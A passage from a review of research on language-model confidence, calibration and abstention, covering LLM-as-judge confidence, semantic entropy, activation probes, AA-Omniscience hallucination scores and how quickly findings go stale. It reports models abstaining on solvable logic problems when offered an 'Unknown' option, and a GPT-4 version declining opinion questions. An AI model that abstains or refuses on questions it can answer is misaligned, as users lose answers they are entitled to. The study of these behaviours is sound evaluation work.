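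By the end of 2023, the evidence already favoured stated confidence for calibration on factual questions and slightly favoured internal probabilities for ranking answers on harder tasks. It did not favour log-probabilities in general, so results from later models could not overturn such a preference.

### A reversal on four GPT models

There was a clearer preference in one application, the use of a language model to judge other texts. A judge that can only reply "4 out of 5" gives many texts the same score. G-Eval, a widely used method, gets a finer score by weighting each possible rating by its probability. If the judge gives a probability of 0.6 to the rating 4 and 0.4 to the rating 3, the score is

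0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6.

In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026) reports that this preference for log-probabilities no longer holds on newer commercial models. The study covers 18 models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families and several open families, but does not test all 18 on any one dataset. The three datasets are SummEval, which contains expert ratings of summaries for consistency, coherence and relevance; AggreFact, which tests whether a text is faithful to its sources; and HelpSteer2, which contains crowd workers' ratings of language model responses.

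In Hsiao's method, the judge answers "True" or "False" and states its confidence from 0 to 100. Besides an ordinary scoring guide, the prompt includes a warning that the judge has been consistently overconfident in past evaluations. It also instructs the judge to argue for "True", then for "False", and then decide, a step called self-debate.

Hsiao could compare stated confidence with G-Eval on only four models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, because no other leading commercial family still returned log-probabilities. On SummEval, stated confidence agreed steadily better with the experts' ratings across the four releases, while G-Eval's agreement fluctuated. Hsiao also measured how much each method's agreement with the experts depended on the experts' agreement with one another, which was highest for consistency and lowest for relevance. This dependence was weaker for G-Eval in the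 two older models and for stated confidence in the two newer ones.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. Each model's sensitivity is the slope of a line through three points, one for each quality that the experts rated. All four models come from one developer. The comparison measures agreement with human ratings, so it does not show whether stated confidence is better calibrated than log-probabilities.

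Hsiao measured the calibration of stated confidence on AggreFact, using ten models and 2,700 examples. The last column shows balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on the true cases and its accuracy on the false ones.

| Model | Calibration error: scoring guide only, with both additions | Change in balanced accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0%, 4.1% | −1.1 |
| o1 | 11.0%, 5.8% | −1.4 |
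| GPT-4.1 | 11.2%, 4.4% | −2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.4%, 5.9% | −1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.7%, 13.5% | −2.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.7%, 7.6% | +0.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 12.7%, 9.1% | +0.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.1%, 3.3% | +1.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.2%, 8.1% | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.1%, 11.2% | −0.3 |

The additions lowered the calibration error of every model. Balanced accuracy fell by an average of 1.8 points in the five older models but rose by 0.7 in the five newer ones. Hsiao attributes the difference to newer models being better at following a complicated prompt.

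However, the newer models were not better calibrated. With both additions, their average error was 7.9%, compared with 6.7% for the older group, and both older GPT models did better than both newer ones. Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, with its error falling from 9.1% to 3.3% (a chart in the same paper gives 8.9% and 3.8%). With the same prompt, the next release, Sonnet 4.6, had an error of 8.1%. Someone who chose this prompt because it worked well with Sonnet 4.5 would have lost most of the benefit by upgrading to Sonnet 4.6.

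Almost all the improvement in calibration came from the warning. The warning alone lowered the error by 4.5 points in the older group and 3.6 in the newer, while self-debate alone made almost no difference. A fixed warning against overconfidence suits overconfident models, but it could make a later model too cautious if that model were already well calibrated.

Hsiao calls the two groups "pre-2025" and "post-2025", but the names refer to generations of training, not release dates. The "pre-2025" group includes GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in June 2025. The "post-2025" group includes GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. Each group contains only five models from three developers. The study also leaves out mathematics, programming and other tasks with answers that can be checked, so it doesn't test how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its own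 answer to a factual question is right.

### When the numbers are no longer available

Outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's calibration test of GPT-4 on most of the newest commercial models. Hsiao lists which of these models return log-probabilities, and for how many possible tokens at each position.

| Model | Release | Log-probabilities returned? | Maximum number of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | Yes | 20 |
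| o1 | December 2024 | No | |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | No | |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | Depends on settings | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Yes | 20 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | November 2025 | No | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | No | |
| All Claude models | | No | |

Google stopped offering log-probabilities after Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Hsiao's main text dates the change to Gemini 3.1 Pro and the appendix dates it to 3.0 Pro. OpenAI has alternated between offering and withholding them, and Anthropic has never offered them. The problem dates back to at least 2023, when Xiong and colleagues cited the lack of token probabilities in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a reason to develop methods that need only text.

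A method that reads log-probabilities might work well on Gemini 3.1 Pro, but nobody outside Google can test this. The method's disappearance from studies of new commercial models is therefore not evidence that it has stopped working. Users of open-weight models can still calculate the probabilities themselves.

Repeated sampling is a partial substitute, as Tian and colleagues showed, but it is slow and imprecise. If a model would give a certain answer 70% of the time, the standard error of an estimate from ten responses is

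√(0.7 × 0.3 / 10) ≈ 0.14,

so estimates of 0.56 or 0.84 would be unsurprising. A hundred responses would reduce the standard error to 0.05 at a hundred times the cost of a single answer. Some commercial models also don't let users adjust the temperature, the setting that controls how random the responses are, so users must accept whatever variation the provider has chosen.

### Comparing answers

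Semantic entropy is a well-known way of using repeated responses. A program groups the responses by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and then measures how evenly they are spread across the groups. If seven responses out of ten mean one thing and three mean another, the entropy is

−0.7 ln 0.7 − 0.3 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.61.

If all ten agree, it is zero. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

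Reading confidence from repeated answers depends on the answers varying when the model is uncertain, and some kinds of training make them vary less. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines whether the probability a model gives to a meaning, rather than to an exact wording, matches how often that meaning is right. It generally did in models without post-training, even those with a billion parameters or fewer. For Mistral 7B, the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions were better calibrated than the version that also had preference training, which was significantly miscalibrated. Calibration could also fail when a model wrote out its reasoning before answering.

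Pretraining and instruction tuning push a model's probabilities towards those in its training data, but preference training does not. The result is therefore a reason to expect methods for reading confidence to work less well on new models with heavy preference training or long reasoning, whatever their size. Changing the architecture may matter less, since comparing answers still worked on the diffusion models that Vazhentsev and colleagues tested.

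Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tested semantic entropy on ten instruction-tuned models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, from five families including Qwen 3.5, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3. The task was to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in three datasets. For comparison, the researchers tested methods that examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. The table gives the worst, best and mean AUROC across the ten models.

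| Method | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| INSIDE (compares activations across several responses) | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| HaloScope (classifier trained on activations) | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| HaMI (classifier trained on activations) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Nguyen and colleagues' classifier | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Semantic entropy was hardly better than chance, but this doesn't show newer models have made it obsolete. Nguyen and colleagues did not run it on older models, and unanswerable questions are a hard test for it. The entropy is zero if the model accepts a question's false assumption in the same way ten times, and also if it abstains ten times. Semantic entropy can therefore fail on this task and still detect inconsistent guesses about answerable questions.

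### Looking inside the model

The two best methods in the table are probes, small classifiers that take a model's activations as input. Nguyen and colleagues based theirs on a study of what determines whether a model answers. Before the first word of a response, a model computes a score for every possible token. They took the highest score among tokens that would begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that would begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". In 97.6% of cases, the sign of this margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained.

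They then attached an adjustable gate to each attention head and each of the other main processing units, and trained the gates to find which parts of the model influenced the margin. In every model, a small set of parts influenced it, between 2.0% and 11.8% of the total. Nguyen and colleagues call this set the commit-abstain circuit. The parts that push the model towards answering generally act in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the decision.

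This pattern recurred in all five families, and the main intervention had an effect in the same direction in each. When Nguyen and colleagues amplified the parts that favour abstaining up to threefold, wrongly answered unanswerable questions fell from 29.6% to 19.7%. But unnecessary abstentions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%, so the intervention mostly made the models more reluctant to answer.

The size of the effects varied more. Removing the parts that favour answering lowered the margin's AUROC by 0.17 on average, but by 0.33 in Qwen 3.5 4B, where it fell from 0.73 to 0.40. The circuit made up 11.8% of the parts in Gemma 3 4B but only 2.0% in Gemma 3 12B. Even within one generation of one family, the circuit's share of the parts in one model is a poor guide to its share in a model of another size.

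Nguyen and colleagues' procedure transferred between models, but they located the circuit and trained a new classifier for each one, including Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 35B, which they added later. When they applied each classifier to new datasets without retraining, it beat the sign of the margin by an average of 6.9 points of accuracy, compared with 12.2 on the original datasets. Anyone who wants to use the method on a later model will need its weights, a set of labelled questions and a new search for the circuit, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

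Simpler corrections also have to be refitted. According to *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025), GPT-4o mini had a raw confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, compared with 22.7% for GPT-4o. A correction can lower that 1.0 to match the actual accuracy, but the right reduction differs between the two models. It also gives every answer that started at 1.0 the same new value, so it can't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4o's calibration error was at most 4.8% on every benchmark after a correction was fitted to it.

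### An "Unknown" option that causes abstention

Researchers can add an "Unknown" option to a test of any model, because this requires neither log-probabilities nor weights. But Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* that the option itself can cause abstention. They have since revised the paper to cover the newer models GPT-5.4 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

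These models answered logic problems, all of them solvable, first with the options "True" and "False" and then with "Unknown" added. They chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points. GPT-5.4 nano was affected most. On the harder of the two sets of problems, it chose "Unknown" 69.4% of the time, and its accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2%. Adding "Unknown" to ordinary multiple-choice questions with four answers made little difference.

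When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose it about as often. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty.

Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing between "True" and "False". The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have answered. But if a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 66% means it knew 32% of the answers and guessed half of the other 68% correctly. About a third of the abstentions would then be on questions the models could solve, and the rest may have been reasonable.

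The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on problems that couldn't be settled, so the choice partly reflects whether a problem can be settled. But the option's bias depends on the model. Across four sizes of Gemma 4, as size increased, the instruction-tuned versions abstained less on solvable problems and the versions without instruction tuning abstained more. The difference between the two versions nearly disappeared in the two largest sizes. A test with an "Unknown" option could therefore make a small model look more cautious than a large one because the small model reacts more strongly to the format.

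In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found a bias in the other direction, with models choosing "none of the above" too rarely. The two results are only loosely comparable, because choosing "none of the above" means judging every listed answer wrong, and the 2022 models mostly had no post-training. Still, anyone who generalized from the earlier result would have expected too few abstentions on Ling and colleagues' logic problems, but there were too many.

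### Has a newer model made the method unnecessary?

A method can still work on newer models but help too little to be worth using. Xiong and colleagues saw signs of this in 2023, when their prompts for reducing overconfidence helped more capable models less. There seems to be no large study of which confidence methods newer models have made unnecessary, but Salsabil, Saha and colleagues carried out a similar study in software engineering, *What Survives the Next Model?* (2026).

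The researchers took 35 techniques that use language models for tasks such as writing, testing and repairing code, all from the 2026 edition of ICSE, a leading software engineering conference. For each technique, they had a model write a prompt from the text of the paper, then gave that prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without tools or a chance to revise its output. The single prompt beat the original technique in 13 cases, had mixed results in 9 and lost in 13. In the abstract, the researchers claim that newer models outperform "between 37% and 63%" of techniques, but they get the upper figure by counting every mixed result as a win for the prompt.

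Techniques that generated several candidate programs and picked one lost to the single prompt in all three cases. Techniques that split a task into explicit stages of reasoning lost in five of nine cases and won in one. Techniques that gave the model information it couldn't work out alone did better. Of the five that used domain-specific rules or procedures, four beat the prompt.

By analogy, a prompt that tells a model to think harder about its confidence may lose its value sooner than a probe, which supplies information that the model's text does not contain. Nobody has tested this prediction, and the analogy has limits. Sampling several programs helps find a good one, which a better model may write at the first attempt. But sampling several answers to measure confidence shows how much they vary, which a single answer cannot show.

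The study also changed both the method and the model. Each original technique ran on the model its inventors had used, which was often older or smaller, while the single prompt ran on Sonnet 4.6. The cases where the prompt did better show that a newer model without the technique can beat an older model with it, but not whether the technique would improve the newer model. Salsabil and colleagues also limited spending to $15 per paper, which covered the full dataset for only 15 of the 35 techniques.

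Suppose that a method for reading confidence has been tested in this way, with the following calibration errors.

| | Without the method | With the method |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Newer model | 0.08 | not tested |

The newer model has a lower error without the method than the older model has with it. Whether to keep using the method depends on the newer model's error with it, which is missing. The newer model's error without the method is 0.08, so the method would be unnecessary if the missing figure were also 0.08, harmful if it were 0.15, and still able to halve the error if it were 0.04. Hsiao tested two additions to the judging prompt and measured the error with and without them in both older and newer models. The additions reduced the average calibration error from 11.3% to 6.7% in the older models and from 11.0% to 7.9% in the newer ones, so they were still useful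 on that task, though less so than before.

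## How much did the measured results change in one year?

Putting the same questions to old and new models is the best way to find out whether a result still holds. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, has done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes wrong answers. In ten months the best score rose from 4.8 to 44, on a scale from −100 to 100. The leading models improved mainly by answering more questions correctly. Some developers also released models that guessed much less than their predecessors, while others released models that guessed more.

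### A penalty for wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from tax and public policy to software libraries. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed those that were ambiguous or too easy. Models answer without web search or other tools. The prompt tells them to say so when they don't know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer".

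A second language model, the grader, sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and abstained (a). One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If N is the total number of questions, then

accuracy = c / N,

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a),

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N.

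The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model didn't get right. The net score, which Jackson and colleagues called the Omniscience Index, applies a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, so answering raises a model's expected score only when its chance of being right is above 50%. The prompt doesn't mention the penalty.

A model that abstained on every question would score 0, which would have ranked it fourth among the 36 models at launch. Every question has an answer, so the test covers gaps in a model's knowledge but not unanswerable questions.

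### The best scores

Artificial Analysis announced the first results in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) on 16 November 2025, with only three models scoring above zero. Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon became the fourth, with 13 points, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. On 4 March 2026, the best score on Artificial Analysis' online *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard was 33. The same model still led on 24 April, but by 5 September a new model led with 44. The last row of the table comes from a revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and is not comparable with the others.

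| Date | Version | Best net score | Highest accuracy | Lowest hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | v1 | 4.8 (Claude 4.1 Opus) | 39% (Grok 4 and GPT-5) | 26% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| 4 March 2026 | v1 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 56% (Gemini 3 Pro) | 25% (Claude 4.5 Haiku) |
| 24 April 2026 | v1 | 33 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 57% (GPT-5.5) | 17% (Grok 4.20) |
| 5 September 2026 | v1 | 44 (GPT-6 Astra) | 67% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 1% (MiniCPM5-1B) |
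| November 2026 | v1.1 | 54 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 68% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 4% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

These are the best results at each date, and the best of a growing number of models tends to rise even if the typical model stays the same. The March leaderboard gave accuracy and hallucination rates for about 250 configurations, counting each setting of a model separately. By the formulas above, 16 of them (about 6%) had a net score above zero, compared with 8% of the models at launch. The March list includes many old and small models, so the two shares don't show a decline. But nearly all the listed models still gave more wrong answers than right ones, even though the best score had risen from 4.8 to 33.

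The choice of questions may also exaggerate the improvement. Jackson and colleagues tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure the final set was hard enough. This puts the models of the time at a disadvantage, as in TruthfulQA, which kept questions that GPT-3 got wrong. A later model with different gaps in its knowledge could score higher without knowing more overall. More recent training data should matter less, because fewer than 2% of the questions first became answerable in 2025.

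### Knowledge and restraint

A model can raise its net score by getting more questions right or by abstaining where it would have been wrong. We can separate the two using the published figures, because the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Claude 4.1 Opus got 36% right and scored 4.8, so it must have been wrong on about 31% of questions. Claude Fable 5.1, a later Anthropic model, got 67% right and scored 43 in September 2026, so it was wrong on about 24%.

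| Out of 100 questions | Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 36 | 67 |
| Wrong | 31 | 24 |
| Partly right or abstained | 33 | 9 |
| Hallucination rate | 31/64 = 48% | 24/33 = 73% |

Fable 5.1 was right more often and wrong less often than the older model, so it would score higher under any penalty for wrong answers. But when it didn't give a fully correct answer, it gave a wrong one about three times out of four, compared with about half the time for the older model.

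Swapping the two models' hallucination rates shows how much each change mattered. With Claude 4.1 Opus's rate of 48%, Fable 5.1 would have been wrong on 16 questions and scored 51. With Fable 5.1's rate of 73%, Claude 4.1 Opus would have been wrong on 47 and scored −11. Greater accuracy therefore raised the score by 46 to 54 points, and the higher hallucination rate lowered it by 8 to 16. Accuracy is an approximate measure of knowledge, since a lucky guess counts as a right answer.

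The totals don't show whether Fable 5.1 guesses where the older model would have abstained. Suppose a newer model learned the answers to 24 of the 33 questions in the "partly right or abstained" row and to 7 of the 31 that the older model got wrong, and responded to all the others as before. It would have 67 right, 24 wrong and 9 in the third row, the same totals as Fable 5.1. Its hallucination rate would have risen from 48% to 73% although it had not guessed on any additional questions. The newer model might instead have replaced many abstentions with guesses. Only a question-by-question comparison of the two models' responses could settle this.

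The March leaderboard allows a fairer comparison of successive releases, because all the figures come from the same date. The net scores below can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% | 87% | −14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high effort) | 56% | 91% | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 33 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 41% | 82% | −8 |
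| GPT-5.1 (high effort) | 38% | 51% | 6 |
| GPT-5.2 (extra-high effort) | 44% | 80% | −1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 46% | 60% | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (maximum effort) | 46% | 61% | 14 |
| GLM-4.7 (reasoning) | 29% | 90% | −35 |
| GLM-5 (reasoning) | 27% | 34% | 2 |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered far more questions correctly than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but when it didn't answer correctly, it was slightly more likely to give a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 39 fewer correct answers than Gemini 3 Pro out of 6,000, but about 1,070 fewer wrong ones, so its net score doubled. GLM-5, from the Chinese developer Z AI, also had a much lower hallucination rate than its predecessor and slightly lower accuracy.

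Reductions this large with so little loss of accuracy suggest that Google and Z AI changed how readily their models abstain. They also show how quickly a finding can go out of date. Tests of Gemini 3 Pro could have supported the claim that Google's best model almost never abstains on questions it can't answer correctly, but that claim would have been wrong after the next release.

The hallucination rate of OpenAI's models fell from 82% in GPT-5 to 51% in GPT-5.1, then rose to 80% in GPT-5.2. Part of the rise may come from the higher effort setting used for GPT-5.2, but even at medium effort its rate was 61%, above GPT-5.1's rate at high effort. An improvement in one release therefore may not carry over to the next.

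### Very low hallucination rates

MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, had a hallucination rate of 1% in September 2026. Such a small model can't hold many specialist facts, so it must have abstained on almost every question. If it got 2% of the questions right, 1% wrong and abstained on the rest, its hallucination rate would be about 1% and its net score would be 1. That score would be higher than GPT-5.2's in March, but the model would be useless as a source of facts.

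A model that mostly fails to produce an answer can still have a fairly low hallucination rate. Gemma 3 270M, one of the smallest models on the March leaderboard, got less than 1% of the questions right, but its rate of 32% was lower than those of Gemini 3.1 Pro and every recent GPT model. The grader counts an empty response as an abstention, so a low rate can reflect a failure to respond as well as caution, as it did for the smallest models in TruthfulQA.

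The March leaderboard gave Claude 4.1 Opus a rate of 0%, compared with 48% at launch. The zero is probably a missing value, because the model has no entry in the detailed results.

Gemini 4 Argon's 4% in November 2026 needs more care, because it is one of Google's large new models. Artificial Analysis highlighted only the top three for each measure, and Argon was not among the top three for net score, where third place had 46. If x is its accuracy, then

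x − 0.04 × (1 − x) can be at most about 0.46,

so x can be at most about 48%. Argon made very few errors, but it left at least half the questions without a fully correct answer.

Gemini 4 Carbon led on net score with 54 and had a hallucination rate of 11%. The same formula implies that it answered about 59% of questions right and about 5% wrong. On the same v1.1 questions, Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% right and 22% wrong, for a net score of 46. That is 9 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones per 100 questions than Carbon. If the two models knew the same facts, Fable's extra answers would have been right about 35% of the time, too seldom to raise its net score under this penalty.

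Jackson and colleagues suggested that a future version might deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. Under that rule, Fable and Carbon would be nearly tied, at 57 and 56.5. Which model is better for factual questions depends on how serious a wrong answer is, and a one-point penalty puts Carbon ahead.

### A new set of questions

According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, v1.1 has 3,000 questions, half as many as v1. The company removed saturated questions, which had become too easy to distinguish between strong models, and 600 questions that it had already published. It also corrected others and added new ones. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

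Removing easy questions affects the three measures differently. In September, Fable 5.1 got 67 of every 100 questions right. If 30 of those 67 were removed, it would have 37 right and 24 wrong out of 70, and its net score would fall from 43 to 19. Its hallucination rate would stay at 73%, because that rate excludes correct answers. Adding new questions or correcting old ones can change all three measures.

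Artificial Analysis reports that most models scored lower on v1.1 than on v1. But Fable 5.1 scored 43 in September and 46 on v1.1, so no fixed correction can convert scores from one version to the other. The rise in the best score from 44 to 54 therefore doesn't show a ten-point improvement.

The 600 published questions are at risk of contamination, in which test questions and answers end up in a model's training data. The model can then recall the answers without having learned the subject. AbstentionBench is more exposed to this because it has no private test set, whereas AA-Omniscience kept 90% of its questions private.

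Only 600 of the 6,000 questions in v1 were published, which limits how far they could have inflated the scores. If Fable 5.1 had memorized all 600, it would still have needed an accuracy of 63% and a net score of 37 on the other 5,400 to reach its overall results. Memorizing the published questions could therefore explain at most six points of its overall net score of 43. This limit wouldn't apply if private questions had also leaked.

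When v1.1 launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared 86 models' scores on the public and private questions. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, and the average model scored 0.2 points lower on the public set. The public questions are therefore a good sample of the whole test, but the comparison is weak evidence about contamination, because the earlier public questions had been removed and developers had not yet had time to train on the new ones. Repeating the comparison in a year would be a better check, since contaminated models should then score higher on the public questions than on the private ones.

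### Three graders in a year

The grader has also changed twice. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed better with human grading than three other models they tried. Google later withdrew it, and Artificial Analysis switched to Gemini 3 Flash, then to GPT-5.6 Luna in August 2026. Nobody can now repeat the original test exactly, even with the original questions.

Graders can disagree about what counts as an abstention. In one example from the grading instructions, the question is who first proposed a certain philosophical thought experiment. The model answers that it doesn't know, but that it might have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. Ginet is correct, but the instructions count the response as an abstention. Grading it as an answer would change both the accuracy and the hallucination rate.

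Scores changed for some models that have been on the leaderboard since 2025, and the change of grader may be the reason. Between November and March, accuracy rose from 39% to 41% for both Grok 4 and GPT-5, and Gemini 3 Pro's net score rose from 13 to 16. In ten repeated runs with a sample of models, Jackson and colleagues found a standard deviation below 0.005, or below half a point if they measured it before multiplying by 100. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain these increases. Artificial Analysis records no change to the test in that period other than the new grader, though a provider may also have altered a model.

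Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that the August update changed most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index by less than a point. The Index combines many tests and also changed in other ways. AA-Omniscience accuracy made up 8% of it at the time, so a five-point change in accuracy would have moved the Index by 0.4 points. The small changes in the Index therefore don't show that the new grader had little effect on AA-Omniscience scores.

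Two or three points are minor compared with the rise from 4.8 to 44, but they matter more for ranking the top models, because first and second place were one point apart in September.

### What counts as the same model?

On the March leaderboard, changing a model's reasoning setting could move its hallucination rate by almost 20 points, so the model's name alone doesn't fully identify what was tested.

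| Model | Settings | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | medium, extra-high | 38%, 44% | 61%, 80% | 0, −1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | no reasoning, maximum | 38%, 40% | 66%, 46% | −3, 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | low, high | 47%, 56% | 85%, 91% | 2, 16 |
| Kimi K2.5 | no reasoning, reasoning | 23%, 34% | 48%, 65% | −14, −8 |

More reasoning improved accuracy in all four models, but it raised the hallucination rate in three and lowered it only in Claude Sonnet 4.6. This adds to the mixed evidence on reasoning effort. It also affects the series of best scores, because if Artificial Analysis tests one generation at medium effort and the next at maximum, some of the difference will come from the effort setting.

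By September, some labels also included a fallback. Claude Fable 5 was listed with "Opus 4.8 Fallback" and Fable 5.1 with "Default Fallback". The labels suggest that a second model answers some questions in place of the first. If so, the score measures both models together, and it could change when Anthropic replaces the fallback, even if Fable stays the same.

### Does another test agree?

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, could provide a second series, because its prompt asks models to state their confidence from 0% to 100%. Artificial Analysis runs the exam but lists only accuracy. In October 2026 it replaced the exam in its Index with HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions whose scores are not comparable with the earlier ones. No published series of calibration errors on a fixed version of the exam seems to cover the whole year.

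Such a series could show calibration improving when later releases had only become better at following the required format. The grading instructions set confidence to 100% whenever a response doesn't state one, so a model that often leaves out its confidence would look overconfident.

Confidence Bench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues used to compare commercial models, covers some of the same releases. The table shows the models' calibration errors on this benchmark next to the hallucination rates from the March leaderboard.

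| Earlier and later release | Hallucination rate | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3.1 Pro | 87%, 50% | 0.198, 0.086 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 | 60%, 61% | 0.141, 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 | 47%, 46% | 0.110, 0.096 |

Gemini improved greatly on both tests. For Claude Opus, calibration error halved while the hallucination rate stayed about the same. The tests may have used different settings, and Confidence Bench has only 200 questions, so small differences mean little. But the Opus result is plausible, since a model can become better calibrated without abstaining more often.

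## What can be known about models that outsiders have not tested?

Outsiders may have no results for a model because nobody has tested it yet, because its developer has changed or withdrawn the version they need, or because the developer has never let them use it. In the first case, anyone with access can run the test. In the other two, outsiders have to rely on old records, the developer's own figures, or forecasts based on other models.

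### Models newer than the study

DeepSeek released R1 Distill, one of the newest models in AbstentionBench, in January 2025. Kirichenko and colleagues posted the AbstentionBench preprint that June and presented the paper at NeurIPS in December. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmark scores into one capabilities index, and models that reach the top stay there for a median of about seven weeks. At that pace, the leading model would have changed about three times before the preprint and six times before the conference. By December, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and Google had released Gemini 3 Pro.

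Such delays are common. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) examined 40 papers and reports that appeared between July 2025 and July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared, with medians of 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints. In one paper, published three days after acceptance, the newest model was still about 287 days old. Only three of the 40 clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor model. Iacono chose the papers by hand for variety, so these figures don't describe the whole field.

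A much larger count comes from medicine. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) measured the time from the release of the newest model family named in a study to the study's publication. The average grew from about four months in early 2023 to about eighteen months in mid-2026.

Much of the delay in randomised trials came from researchers choosing old models rather than from slow research. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. Most of the trials (62%) tested a discontinued model family, compared with 16% of preprints. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues looked only at families still receiving new releases, trials were no further behind than other studies, although only 22 trials remained in that comparison.

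A model's age is an imperfect guide to how far behind it is, since a developer can release a strong model and a weak one on the same day. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used Epoch's index instead. They identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming and other fields, and could calculate a gap for 12,668 of them. In the median paper, the best model tested scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, a little less than the typical gap between model generations.

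The size of that gap is uncertain because most papers don't state when their tests took place. Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed that testing happened 180 days before publication. Assuming a full year instead lowers the median gap to 3.83 points, and assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The median was 3.52 points for the 746 papers that gave a usable date. The gap widened over time under every assumption they tried.

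They also estimate that 52.5% of the papers' abstracts state their conclusions about AI in general rather than about the models tested. They did not repeat any of the studies, so they cannot tell how many of these conclusions would not hold for newer models.

Abstention is fairly easy to test. The short version of AbstentionBench needs about 2,000 responses per model, so researchers could test a new release within days if they had access to it.

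### Closed models that change or disappear

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from opinion polls in March but only 22.1% in June. For example, when asked about the future importance of the United States, the June version replied that it had no personal opinions. AbstentionBench treats questions of opinion as ones on which a model should abstain, so the June version would have looked far better by its standards.

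GPT-3.5 answered almost every question in both March and June, but 27% of its opinions changed. Some variation is normal, since a model can give different answers to the same question. When Chen and colleagues ran each version twice, the March version's answers differed between runs on 2.8% of questions and the June version's on 7.0%. The change between versions was much larger than this chance variation. Without the repeated runs, readers could not have told how much of the 27% came from the update.

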